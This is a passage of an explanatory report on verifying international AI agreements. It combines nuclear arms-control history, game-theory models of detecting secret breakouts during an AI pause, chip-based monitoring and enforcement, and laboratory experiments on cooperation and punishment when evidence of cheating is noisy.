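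That last weakness is serious in the inspection game. If detection only cancels B's gain, b is zero and d/(d + b) equals one, so A would have to inspect every year to deter B.

Iklé therefore thought that the response had to leave the violator worse off than before. The injured country then has to make what the article calls a "double sacrifice" by spending more on its own defence and accepting the risk of a faster arms race. This sacrifice also reduces what A gains from inspecting. If A loses 5 points by punishing B and has to punish any cheating it finds, an inspection that uncovers cheating saves A only 5 of the 10 points it would have lost. Inspections are then worthwhile for A only if B cheats at least one year in five, twice as often as before. If A lost more than 9 points by punishing B, it would prefer not to inspect at all.

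Sceptics of arms control believe this is how Washington behaves. The American defence think tank NIPP (2026) argues that US governments are reluctant to denounce violations because they want to protect the negotiating process, and that they go on observing agreements long after their opponents have stopped. On this view, an agreement may last a long time because the US tolerates violations.

Roberts is less pessimistic, noting that Iklé did not mean the question to be rhetorical and later ran the US arms control agency. By 2001 the United States had joined more than thirty arms control measures, so presidents and senators evidently did not think that cheating made them worthless. Many of these measures had bodies that Iklé had not foreseen, where members could discuss suspected violations before punishing anyone. One was the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the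 Soviet Union set up in 1972 under the first SALT agreements. Evidence remained a weak point. Many allies distrusted American accusations, and the Clinton administration failed to convince critics that a pharmaceutical plant it had bombed in Sudan was involved in weapons work. Roberts suspects that some of them found it easier to dispute the evidence than to join in the punishment.

### Three inspections or seven

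In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so some tremors would need on-site inspection. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses the dispute as a warning for designers of AI agreements. It argues that both numbers were set by political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than by technical experts, and that both also reflected the risk of inspectors spying. The two sides also disagreed over procedures and treaty language, so the number of inspections was not the only obstacle to the ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one kind that would have required inspectors on the ground.

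Von Stengel's model deals with limited inspections of this kind and helps show what the two numbers might have meant. Suppose that twenty suspicious tremors occur in a year, that the Soviet Union wants to hide one test among them, and that an inspection always reveals a test. The Americans commit to the best random method for choosing which tremors to inspect. The Soviet Union complies while any inspections remain and tests once none are left. The table gives the chance that the inspections run out before the last tremor.

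| Inspections a year | If detection costs as much as a hidden test gains | If detection costs eight times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72% | 22% |
| 7 | 37% | 0.2% |

If the penalty is light, even seven inspections leave a large chance of a hidden test. If the penalty is heavy, the Americans can save inspections for later in the year, and the four extra inspections almost remove the risk. How many inspections a government thought were enough therefore depended partly on its answer to Iklé's question, which seismologists could not provide.

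Technical uncertainty still mattered, because politicians could choose which uncertainties to stress. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. The effect was real, but its usefulness depended on the geology, the difficulty of building the cavity and the other traces the work would leave. Drawing on the historian Nancy Gallagher, Daley recounts that opponents of a ban assumed conditions that favoured cheating and treated any remaining possibility of it as reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard decoupling would be and what a cheating state would risk, and neither side's standard followed from the science alone.

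### When inspection itself is a threat

Khrushchev's government had a reason to resist inspections even if it had no plans to cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, develop a general theory of this problem. Rivals could save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, yet such agreements are very rare. Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is monitoring. It has to show enough of a state's weapons to assure others that it is complying without endangering the state's security, but the same information may reveal its other capabilities or targets for an attack. When no level of openness meets both conditions, the rivals keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

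Losing secrets also makes an agreement harder to enforce. Suppose that in the repeated game inspections reveal secrets, which lowers B's payoff by 1 point a year. Ending the agreement would then lower B's payoff by only 1 point a year instead of 2, so the detection probability needed to deter cheating doubles, from one in nine to two in nine. If revealing the secrets lowers B's payoff by 1.5 points a year, the required probability doubles again, to four in nine.

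The severity of the problem depends on the technology. Daley cites Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missiles in silos with biological weapons. Silos are large, fixed and distinctive, so satellites can count them without anyone entering a base. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and to find out which, an inspector has to enter a factory full of commercial secrets. AI data centres fall somewhere in between. The largest are easy to spot, but the same chips may serve a commercial chatbot and an intelligence agency on the same day.

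Baker thinks the difficulty is manageable. Nearly all states have disclosed where their civilian nuclear facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. Disclosing the location of a data centre is no more demanding. But Baker's optimism depends on having ways to check chips without exposing what runs on them, and on setting up a limited system early that governments can expand when they have the political will. The precedents are also stronger for locations than for records of use, because disclosing a missile base's location reveals much of what is secret about it at once, while regular reports on a data centre's activity reveal a little more every day.

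### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that advances in monitoring may not help. The argument concerns a deal in which the United States and China would each have to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. The deal would give each side warning without limiting either side's training. Daley thinks such a deal is plausible only if neither government expects a small lead to become permanent. A government that expected its own lead to last would have no reason to warn its rival.

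Even when both governments want the deal, the tools that make violations easier to find also make honest data more revealing. Regular reports on total chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of faults could show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, power use and job advertisements, this data might reveal when the next model is due. The inspected government must also consider what its rival could extract from the stored data in five years with better AI.

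A government that fears spying hands over less. That leaves more doubt about its compliance, so the other government asks for more access. Domestic opponents of the agreement can make matters worse by citing every conceivable way of cheating as proof that the standard of verification is too low. Meeting a higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which renews the fear of spying. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can thus narrow the room for agreement.

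The repeated game shows that this is possible in principle. Suppose that new analytical tools raise the detection probability from one in nine to one in six, but that the extra leakage lowers B's payoff by 1 point a year. Deterring B now requires a detection probability of two in nine, so an agreement that held before the new tools now fails. If the leakage lowered B's payoff by only 0.2 points, the required probability would be about one in eight, and the tools would make the agreement safer. Daley does not estimate the leakage for any real system, and the argument depends on its size.

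Daley's main proposed remedy is to reduce leakage by making monitoring "filterable", which means that the inspected side can check what the system collected, kept and passed on, and that the finding on compliance is separated from all other information. A technical body would test how much leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other data. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that these methods work for a whole agreement against a determined state. No such system can stop intelligence agencies from drawing conclusions from other sources.

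Daley also wants to make it harder for opponents to manufacture doubt. Experts would test possible ways of cheating against assumptions agreed beforehand, disclose who paid for the work and let others repeat it. A panel that both sides trust would keep dangerous details secret but publish its conclusions and their uncertainty. Requests for more access would have to rest on tested evidence. The arrangement would not help if either government distrusted the panel.

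Finding a forbidden training run after its owner has finished and copied the model would be too late. Daley therefore asks for checks during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that rise in steps, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access. These proposals answer part of Iklé's question, though Daley leaves open which governments would impose the penalties and what they would lose by doing so.

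Daley hopes joint testing can begin before negotiators commit to positions, as it did for the nuclear test ban. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and trying out ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is moving too fast for that timetable, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing that could start as parallel national or unofficial exercises involving laboratories, chip makers and cloud companies.

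## Models of a secret advance during an AI pause

In the inspection games, the response window is fixed. In an AI pause it would probably shrink, because factories would keep making chips while both sides paused model development. A government that began cheating in the second year would have more computing power than one that began in the first. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models the effect on a pause between two countries and offers the result as a test that Plan A, with its five-year pause, would have to pass.

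### How fast a follower could catch up

In Gan's example, one country is six months behind another. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning what the leader has already worked out, which Gan calls diffusion. At the start, diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to learn as it draws closer and must rely on its own slower research, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. Gan derived the 81 percent from the six- and 12-month figures, which are judgments by the AI Futures Project.

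During the pause, both countries stop raising capability but continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has 12 months to find out and restart its own work before the follower overtakes it. The leader could cheat too, and in the main example Gan assumes the follower has 12 months to notice.

### What it takes to deter a breakout

In Gan's model, each of two countries values survival at 1 and control over what AI makes possible at a further 4. They share that control equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out both values is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

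| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the other does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

These payoffs come in the same order as those of the prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries would race.

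Gan measures the strength of monitoring by m, the average number of times a month it would find proof of a secret programme. If the cheat needs w months to succeed, the chance that monitoring finds proof in time is 1 − e^(−mw). If it does, the other country restarts and both end up in the race, which is worth 1.0. Otherwise, the cheat gets 3.2.

A country complies if this gamble is worth no more than the 2.5 it gets by pausing. That holds when its chance of escaping detection is at most 1.5/2.2, or 68 percent, so a 32 percent chance of detection within the window is enough to deter it. With a 12-month window, m has to be at least 0.0319, and at that rate the average wait for proof is about 31 months. The repeated game needed only a one-in-nine chance of detection each year, because a cheat caught there lost every later year of cooperation.

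The threat to restart the race is credible because a country that discovers a breakout gets a payoff of 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting. The cheater in Gan's model also has something to lose, unlike the violator Iklé worried about. If the race resumes, the cheating country gets 1.0 instead of 2.5, because racing is dangerous for both countries.

Deterrence requires a minimum m. There is also a maximum, because each country has to pay for the monitoring and will refuse if it costs more than the country gains by cooperating instead of racing. In the example, each country pays 27m and gains 1.5, so neither will accept an m above 0.0556. At the start of the pause, the monitoring needed for deterrence costs each country 0.86, so both can agree to it.

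This kind of deterrence gives little protection if a government cheats anyway. At the floor, an attempted breakout succeeds 68 percent of the time. At the ceiling, the most monitoring the two countries would ever pay for, it still succeeds about 51 percent of the time. Cutting that chance to 10 percent would take an m of about 0.19 and cost each country 5.2, twice what the pause is worth to it. A leader who trusted the 32 percent figure would therefore be relying on an estimate of what the rival wants, and if that estimate were wrong, the inspectors would probably find out too late.

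Gan models deterrence, and nobody cheats in this equilibrium, so the result cannot show how much cheating two governments could tolerate if they knew or assumed it was happening.

### How growing compute shortens the window

Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months, whether or not there is a pause. Quadrupling research compute only doubles research speed, but the growth in compute still cuts the follower's catch-up time by more than half within two years.

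| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, each country | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, when the window is down to 6.89 months, the least monitoring that would deter cheating equals the most that both countries would accept. After that, monitoring strong enough to deter would leave both countries worse off than the race, so they would reject it. The gap between the two countries' models would still be the same as on the first day, so an observer comparing them would notice nothing unusual.

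The date depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could be sustained until month 31.8 of the example's 36-month pause, after which the scheduled restart would come before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. Speed of response matters almost as much as cost. If the injured country needed a month to restart its programme, the date would be earlier, at month 14.8, and if it needed two months, at month 10.9. The date would also be month 10.9 if compute doubled every three months. If compute stopped growing, the window would stay at 12 months. Plan A's joint control over the supply of new chips could therefore help sustain the pause as much as its audits.

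An agreement can also last longer if it makes the pause more valuable. Gan considers a treaty that requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader and verifies that it does. In the example, this lowers the risk of catastrophe under the pause by about a third. The lower risk makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, and extends cooperation to month 25.5.

The window is shorter when rivals are closer together. A follower six months behind, with as much compute as the leader and relying only on its own research, would catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement could then begin at Gan's baseline cost, which requires a window of 6.89 months, but one could at half that cost, which requires only 3.45 months. The MIRI researchers' rough estimate that a Chinese company would take six months to catch up is also below the 6.89 months required at baseline.

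If the two countries were exactly level, a secret programme would be ahead on its first day, so the window makes sense only if a breakout needs a lead of a certain size. The agreement lasts until month 12.4 if that lead is 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, but never starts if six months' worth is enough.

### Waiting for the other side to stop

Gan's model starts after both countries have stopped. Getting them to stop is a separate problem, and better monitoring can make it harder. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology until each irrevocably decides to stop. Advancing the technology risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits, while using what they have already built is safe. Past a certain point, each firm would rather stop if the other does too. If each sees the other's decisions immediately, they never go beyond that point, because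 a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and have no reason to continue alone.

When news travels slowly, a firm that stops loses ground to a rival that is still racing, and the danger continues until the rival finds out. With enough delay, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, though equilibria in which both firms stop also exist. In the paper's numerical example, if one unit of time is a year, disaster would strike after one year of racing on average, yet racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium only when news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. With faster news, both firms eventually stop, but each would still prefer to stop second, so they race past the safe point. The shorter the delay, the less they overshoot.

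Doubts about the rival do more damage. Suppose each firm thinks that the other may be a type that never stops, whatever it learns. Fudenberg and Koh call this type "crazy", though for a government it could as well be a rival whose leaders do not believe in the danger. The outcome then depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

- With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
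- With a middling amount, two rational firms can both stop on a date that each expects the other to keep, but they can also race forever.
- With a lot, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and the chance that two rational firms race forever has an upper limit that falls with the square of the odds that the rival is rational.

Transparency shifts the boundaries between these zones, but it doesn't always help. The table gives the value, in years of current profit, of the options open to a firm that thinks there is about an 8 percent chance its rival is rational, for three speeds at which news travels.

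| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Stop on the expected date | Race on until news of the rival's stop arrives | Stop first and hope that the rival follows | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 12 months | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When confirmation takes 40 months, waiting for it adds too much danger, so each rational firm does best to stop on the agreed date. When it takes 12 months, waiting is better than stopping, so neither firm keeps the date. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so both firms race. Stopping first becomes the better choice only when news arrives within about half a year. At delays between roughly 28 and 7 months, monitoring is therefore fast enough to undermine a shared stopping date but too slow to make stopping first worthwhile.

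Even beyond that gap, the gain is modest at this level of trust. Fudenberg and Koh's upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever is about 90 percent with a six-month delay and about 30 percent with instant news. If each firm thought its rival had a one-in-three chance of being rational, instant news would lower the limit to 1 percent.

Daley worried that stronger monitors leak more secrets. In this model, monitoring hurts even without leaks, because it lets each side wait at little risk until the other has stopped. Two governments that agreed to halt large training runs on the same morning could each be tempted to wait a few weeks to check that the other had done so. Halting in small steps, with each step verified before the next, would presumably reduce the gain from stopping late. The result also assumes that stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if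 firms could resume, the threat of resuming might enforce an earlier stop, though it might also sustain races that go further.

### When the best models stay inside

AI laboratories often use stronger models internally than the ones they sell. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a paper on racing and restraint at different levels of risk, Fudenberg and Koh examine how this affects firms that are "pacing", or advancing no faster than safety research. Each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a new model, after a fixed lag L. It keeps pacing until a release is inconsistent with the rival pacing, and after that it always races.

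A firm that cheats gains a lead of L × (1 − g), where L is the lag before its rival responds and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If safety research runs at half of top speed and the lag is a year, the lead is six months of full-speed work. The rival never closes the gap, because both firms go equally fast from then on. The cheating firm earns higher profits until a disaster, if one occurs.

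L\*, the longest lag that sustains restraint, is the lag at which cheating is worth the same as pacing. The formula gives the limits below, assuming that a year of full-speed work raises a firm's profits by about 20 percent and cuts its rival's by about 10 percent, that firms discount the future at 30 percent a year, and that safety research runs at half of top speed.

| Yearly risk of disaster once capability has passed safety | Longest lag at which firms can keep pacing |
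|---|---|
| 5% or less | none |
| 6% | about 10 months |
| 7% | about 2 years |
| 9% | about 6 years |
| 10% or more | any lag |

At 10 percent or more, a firm that expects its rival to pace would not race ahead of safety even if nobody ever noticed, because the danger it created would also threaten its own profits. But for every lag there is also an equilibrium in which both firms race, because a firm that holds back alone does not remove the danger its rival is creating.

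Gan's model gives the opposite result when the risk is high. Gan reran the game with the AI Futures Project's own figures, under which a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. A leader that caught the follower cheating would then rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would be empty and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. The threat works only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and by month 10.4 the agreement is no longer worth keeping. The two results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firm knows that its own advance would bring on the danger, while Gan's follower still finds a breakout worth trying. Which of them a real government resembled would depend on whether its leaders believed that their own secret programme could kill them.

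In the range where the lag matters, firms can make restraint easier to sustain by showing their internal progress before release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, outside testers, such as those from the non-profit METR, who work inside a company and track its research. The equivalent for two governments would be inspectors who see training runs as well as finished models, which Daley also wanted.

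### Chips that report and chips that refuse

In the models so far, the other side responds to cheating by deciding to restart. Designers of AI chips might make part of that response automatic. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses chips with an added security processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could produce trustworthy reports about what the chip has computed and block forbidden work, for example by preventing the chip from training a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety tests.

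In a monitoring-only agreement, the chips report how they are used, and a government that sees a violation responds by other means, most likely by leaving the agreement. In a chip-enforced agreement, the rules are built into the chips, and changing them requires cryptographic signatures from all or most members, so no member can leave overnight.

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that relies on monitoring alone would probably hold better than the chip-enforced version. They argue from a simple game in which two blocs get 1 each if they keep an agreement. Winning an unrestricted race is worth 1.5, losing it is worth nothing, and the race has a 10 percent chance of destroying both. A bloc that defects first and wins with probability P can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × P, so it does better by staying in as long as P is below 0.74. If the other bloc responds quickly, P should be close to 0.5, well below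 that threshold, and the agreement would hold.

A monitoring-only agreement permits that quick response because the injured side's chips are not locked, so it can use them for the forbidden work the same day. Under chip enforcement, a state that secretly found a flaw in the security processor might unlock a very large number of chips at once while its rivals' chips stayed locked. It could also refuse to sign any change that would unlock them. The probability that the first defector wins could then rise well above 0.74. In Gan's terms, the locks lengthen the time needed to restart, and each month of that delay shortens the pause by about four months.

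The speed that makes monitoring-only agreements stable would also make their collapse more dangerous. Large numbers of unrestricted chips would be available, so once one side left, both could rush into work they had avoided for years. Aarne and Petrie call this a compute overhang. A larger stock of chips increases the overhang and shortens Gan's window. Aarne and Petrie would prefer chip enforcement if a few hours of rule-breaking could give a state a decisive advantage, but in 2025 they did not find such an advantage plausible.

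According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), most of the hardware mechanisms that are ready serve monitoring or administrative controls. Those that a treaty would need most, such as on-chip meters, proof of what a training run did and remote off-switches, are still in development. Neither kind of mechanism would help with undeclared data centres, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats finding those as the part of verification most likely to fail.

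### Changing the assumptions

Gan says that no evidence guided the values placed on survival and control, and those values largely determine the results. If control were worth 2 instead of 4, a successful breakout would be worth 1.6, the same as the pause, and no monitoring would be necessary. If it were worth 6, deterrence would need a 44 percent chance of detection instead of 32 percent, and the agreement would stop being supportable at about month 12. Aarne and Petrie's threshold is just as sensitive to the assumed values. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the first defector needs only a 56 percent chance of victory. They also count defeat by a rival as no better than human extinction, which makes a race look less attractive than it would to most governments. So month 18.9 should not be read as a forecast for any treaty. The direction of the effects is more certain. Whatever the payoffs,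 a shorter window needs stronger monitoring, and growing compute shortens the window.

Gan also counts a country as beaten once its rival's models pass the level at which the country froze its own. In the physical part of the example, this is not obviously a defeat. A follower that cheated from the first day and went undetected for all 36 months would overtake the leader's frozen models. But after the scheduled restart, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6, because the follower would have no one left to learn from and its own research would run at about an eighth of the leader's pace. The breakout would benefit the follower only if it could use its temporary lead for something decisive.

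All these games have two players, though part of *Racing to Ruin* extends to more firms. When every firm sees every decision immediately, each one that stops at the safe point knows that the rest will see it and follow in turn. Slow news or doubts about a single firm could break that chain at any point. In Gan's game, the floor depends on the country that is hardest to deter and the ceiling on the country that gains least from the pause, so adding countries could narrow the gap between floor and ceiling but not widen it. Inequality between two countries also narrows the gap. If the leader expected to win 55 percent of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower would gain less from pausing, and the agreement would last only to month 10.8.

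Treating cheating as all-or-nothing matters most for agreements where everyone expects a little of it. In Gan's model, the follower either complies or restarts its whole research programme. In Aarne and Petrie's, the agreement collapses as soon as anyone detects a defection of any size. They accept that real violations range from some private research on defeating the chips to a secret data centre, and they think an agreement could recover from a small one if the violator submitted to more intrusive inspections for a time. Firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can choose any speed, which allows them to cheat a little. But they keep to their pace because any departure would start a permanent race, so a firm that cheats has no reason to hold back. None of these models includes false alarms, which would make such a severe response more damaging.

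Gan's formulas also give a rough estimate for a smaller violation. Suppose the follower secretly uses only a tenth of its research compute. Its own research then runs at about a third of the usual speed, but if it keeps learning from the leader's existing work as fast as before, the simplest version of the model has it catching up in about 20 months instead of 12. Inspectors get more time, but they also have a tenth as much to find. If their chance of finding proof each month fell in proportion, they would have about a 6 percent chance of catching the programme before it succeeded, far short of the 32 percent needed to deter it. To reach 32 percent, their monthly chance of finding proof would have to be three-fifths of what it is for the full programme. Whether a small hidden programme can be tolerated therefore depends heavily on how much it can learn from work the other side did before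 the pause, which an agreement on chips does not limit.

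## Laboratory experiments on cooperation when cheating is hidden

Theory can show that A and B could keep an agreement going with unreliable evidence, but not whether they would. To study this, economists have paid volunteers, mostly students, to play games in which the evidence of cheating is sometimes wrong.

### Defections that may be accidents

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 people at a Harvard laboratory play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the computer sometimes reversed a player's choice. In most sessions it did so one time in eight. Players saw what their partner did but not what the partner meant to do, so any defection could have been an accident. After each round the match had a seven in eight chance of continuing, and when it ended the players moved on to new partners.

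A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained between 3 and 8, depending on the session. When the partner gained 4, each payoff was one point lower than the matching payoff for A and B. In the last four matches of that version, when players had some experience, they cooperated in 49 percent of rounds. When the partner gained 3, always defecting was the only equilibrium, and players cooperated 32 percent of the time. When the partner gained 5 or 8, they cooperated about 60 percent of the time.

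Rare errors did not visibly reduce cooperation. In the 8-point game, people cooperated in 78 percent of rounds when the computer made no errors, 82 percent when it reversed one choice in sixteen and 59 percent when it reversed one in eight. Players adapted to the errors by becoming more patient. They kept cooperating after a partner's first defection 42 percent of the time without errors and 77 percent of the time with one error in sixteen. Many players in the latter condition explained afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was a mistake.

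Waiting for a second defection makes sense at these error rates. Even with one error in eight, a partner who always means to cooperate will defect in both of two given consecutive rounds only one time in 64. The table shows what some strategies earned per match against the mix of strategies people used.

| Strategy | Share of players, 4-point game | Points per match | Share of players, 8-point game | Points per match |
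|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 17% | 8.5 | 23% | 21.0 |
| Defect forever after one defection | 7% | 8.4 | 4% | 24.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 6% | 8.7 | 7% | 29.0 |
| Retaliate once after two defections running | 0% | 8.7 | 20% | 29.7 |
| Defect forever after three rounds running with a defection | 28% | 9.0 | 11% | 29.2 |
| Defect in the first round, then play as in the row above | 0% | 9.5 | 0% | 28.9 |

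In the 8-point game, a player who stopped cooperating for good after the first defection earned 19 percent less than one who waited for two defections and then retaliated once. With A and B's payoffs, the differences between strategies were small. The best strategy in use earned 9.0 points, compared with 8.5 for always defecting, while two players who always cooperated would have averaged 14. Waiting before retaliating seems to raise earnings much only when the bargain is valuable.

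People were also less likely to repair a breakdown than to overlook a first defection. In the 4-point game they overlooked 63 percent of first defections, but once they had begun punishing, they returned to cooperation in only 18 percent of the rounds that followed. Under Molander's formula, they could have forgiven half of all defections.

A player who waits for two defections in a row before retaliating can be exploited by a partner who defects every other round. With A and B's payoffs and no errors, the exploiter would average 4 points a year and the patient side 1, the same as it would get with no agreement. The last row of the table shows a milder form of exploitation that would have earned the most in the 4-point game, yet nobody seems to have used it. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that exploiting others in this way goes against people's intuitions about cooperation, and that the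 extra gain was small. A government with analysts looking for gaps in its rival's policy would be more likely to find this strategy.

Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment from *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* for a 2016 study of replicability, and FORRT's page on the paper lists the replication as successful.

### Evidence that only one side sees

Fudenberg's players saw the same moves, whereas governments often have secret evidence about each other. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) ran an experiment with 206 people at New York University to test how much this difference matters.

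After each round, a match had a nine in ten chance of continuing, and cooperating gave the partner 3.8 times what it cost the player. Some players saw each other's choices exactly. The rest saw signals of each other's choices that were wrong one time in ten. In some of these matches both partners saw both signals, while in others each saw only the signal about the other's choice and could not tell what the other had seen.

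| What players saw | Rounds in which they cooperated | Cooperation right after a bad signal about a partner, by players who had cooperated | Estimated share with lenient strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's actual choices | 46% | 41% | 33% |
| Both noisy signals, shared | 58% | 55% | 48% |
| Only the noisy signal about the partner | 46% | 47% | 51% |

In theory, private signals should have made cooperation much harder. Green and Porter's firms could punish a price drop that they knew cheating had not caused, because they all saw it and acted together. But when only one player sees a bad signal, and that player trusts the partner, the player does better to ignore it, which leaves the partner free to cheat. Theorists have found equilibria that avoid this problem, but they depend on finely tuned random choices.

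The players with private signals nevertheless cooperated as often as those who saw everything. Aoyagi and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of them kept a running score of their partner's behaviour. The score started at zero, rose by one with each good signal, fell by one with each bad signal, and stayed between minus two and two. These players cooperated as long as the score was zero or higher, so a partner whose score had reached two could set off two bad signals in a row without losing their cooperation.

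Two parties can apparently cooperate without a shared signal, though their choices match slightly less often. Pairs with private signals made the same choice in 66 percent of rounds, compared with 71 percent for pairs with shared signals. In the published version, Aoyagi and colleagues (2019) conclude that people partly offset the harm from noise by changing their strategies.

Better-matched evidence may help cooperation less than theory suggests. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) gave some players signals whose correlation depended on both players' choices, which in theory can sustain cooperation. Many of these players took the correlation into account, but the group cooperated no more than players with uncorrelated signals, who were more lenient. Talking seems to help more. In laboratory experiments with noisy evidence, players kept cooperation stable only when they could communicate before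 every round, partly because talking made them more forgiving. The American sugar refiners used their meetings in much the same way.

Both main experiments are more informative about false alarms than about well-hidden cheating. In Aoyagi and colleagues' design, a defection produced a bad signal nine times in ten, and Fudenberg's players saw every defection. Neither experiment tested a chance of detection as low as the one in nine that was enough to deter cheating in A and B's game.

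### Punishing on doubtful evidence

Players in these two-person games can punish only by refusing to cooperate any further. Members of a larger agreement can also single out a suspected cheater for sanctions, at some cost to themselves. Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, studied such targeted punishment with 339 students at the University of New South Wales, who played in groups of three for 50 rounds.

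In each round, every student received 20 tokens and either kept them or put them all into a common fund. Each contribution paid each of the three group members 10 points, so they earned 30 points each if everybody contributed and 20 each if nobody did. In half of the sessions, the public record wrongly listed a contributor as having kept the tokens one time in ten. In some groups, members could then spend points to reduce one another's earnings. Regular punishment took away 3 points for each point spent, but no more than the punished member had earned in that round from the fund and any kept tokens. Strong punishment took away 6 points for each point spent, without that limit.

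| | No punishment | Regular punishment | Strong punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, accurate records | 5.6 | 12.4 | 17.6 |
| Average contribution, one false record in ten | 4.0 | 9.6 | 16.0 |
| Net earnings, accurate records | 22.8 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Net earnings, one false record in ten | 22.0 | 19.1 | 23.5 |

With accurate records, average earnings rose with the severity of punishment. With false records, groups that had regular punishment contributed more than groups that could not punish, but earned less because they kept paying to punish one another throughout the game. This difference in earnings is statistically significant in Ambrus and Greiner's regression but not in their simpler comparison of groups. Groups with strong punishment earned about as much as groups that could not punish.

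Part of the damage came from punishing people who had contributed, which made them less likely to contribute in the next round. The effect was stronger when the punishment was harsher. Some students also punished members with clean records, even in the first round, when there were no earlier offences to avenge.

As behaviour improves, a larger share of the bad records are also false. With regular punishment, just under half of the students contributed in a typical round, and about one bad record in twelve was false. With strong punishment, four in five contributed, and nearly three bad records in ten were false. If everybody had contributed, every bad record would have been false. The same arithmetic applies to an inspectorate, because a larger share of its alarms are false when members comply better.

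*Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) gave participants much less reliable evidence of what others had contributed. The 192 participants in Bonn played in groups of four for ten rounds and could contribute any part of 20 units. Depending on the session, they saw another member's true contribution every time, nine times in ten or half the time, and otherwise saw a wrong number chosen at random. Punishing another member cost 1 unit and took 3 units from that member.

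When half of the signals about members' contributions were wrong, people punished more often, though less severely each time. Members who had contributed little received little punishment and barely changed their behavior, while many generous members were punished too. With one signal in ten wrong, groups did about as well as groups that could not punish. With half wrong, they did worse, although they could have avoided the loss by not punishing.

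In the two-player games, noise made people more patient. The difference may be that a player who defects in reply to a doubtful signal puts the relationship at risk, while punishing one group member costs the punisher only a unit or two. If so, governments with weak evidence of cheating might be quicker to impose cheap sanctions than to leave an agreement.

Grechenig and colleagues conclude that when information is poor, a high standard of proof may serve a community better than easy punishment, even if it rules out sanctions. They see the same logic in international law, which limits sanctions, and in the many treaties that require members to share information. But Sousa (2010) found that punishment could not sustain cooperation when enforcement was unlikely and most free-riders escaped.

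Voting may be a compromise between the two. A later experiment, reported in *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2015), let groups punish a member only by majority vote. Whether records were accurate or faulty, cooperation and earnings were higher than when individuals punished on their own, mainly because voting reduced the punishment of contributors. Majority voting needs at least three members, so the United States and China could not use it in an agreement between just themselves.

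### When hidden violations come to light

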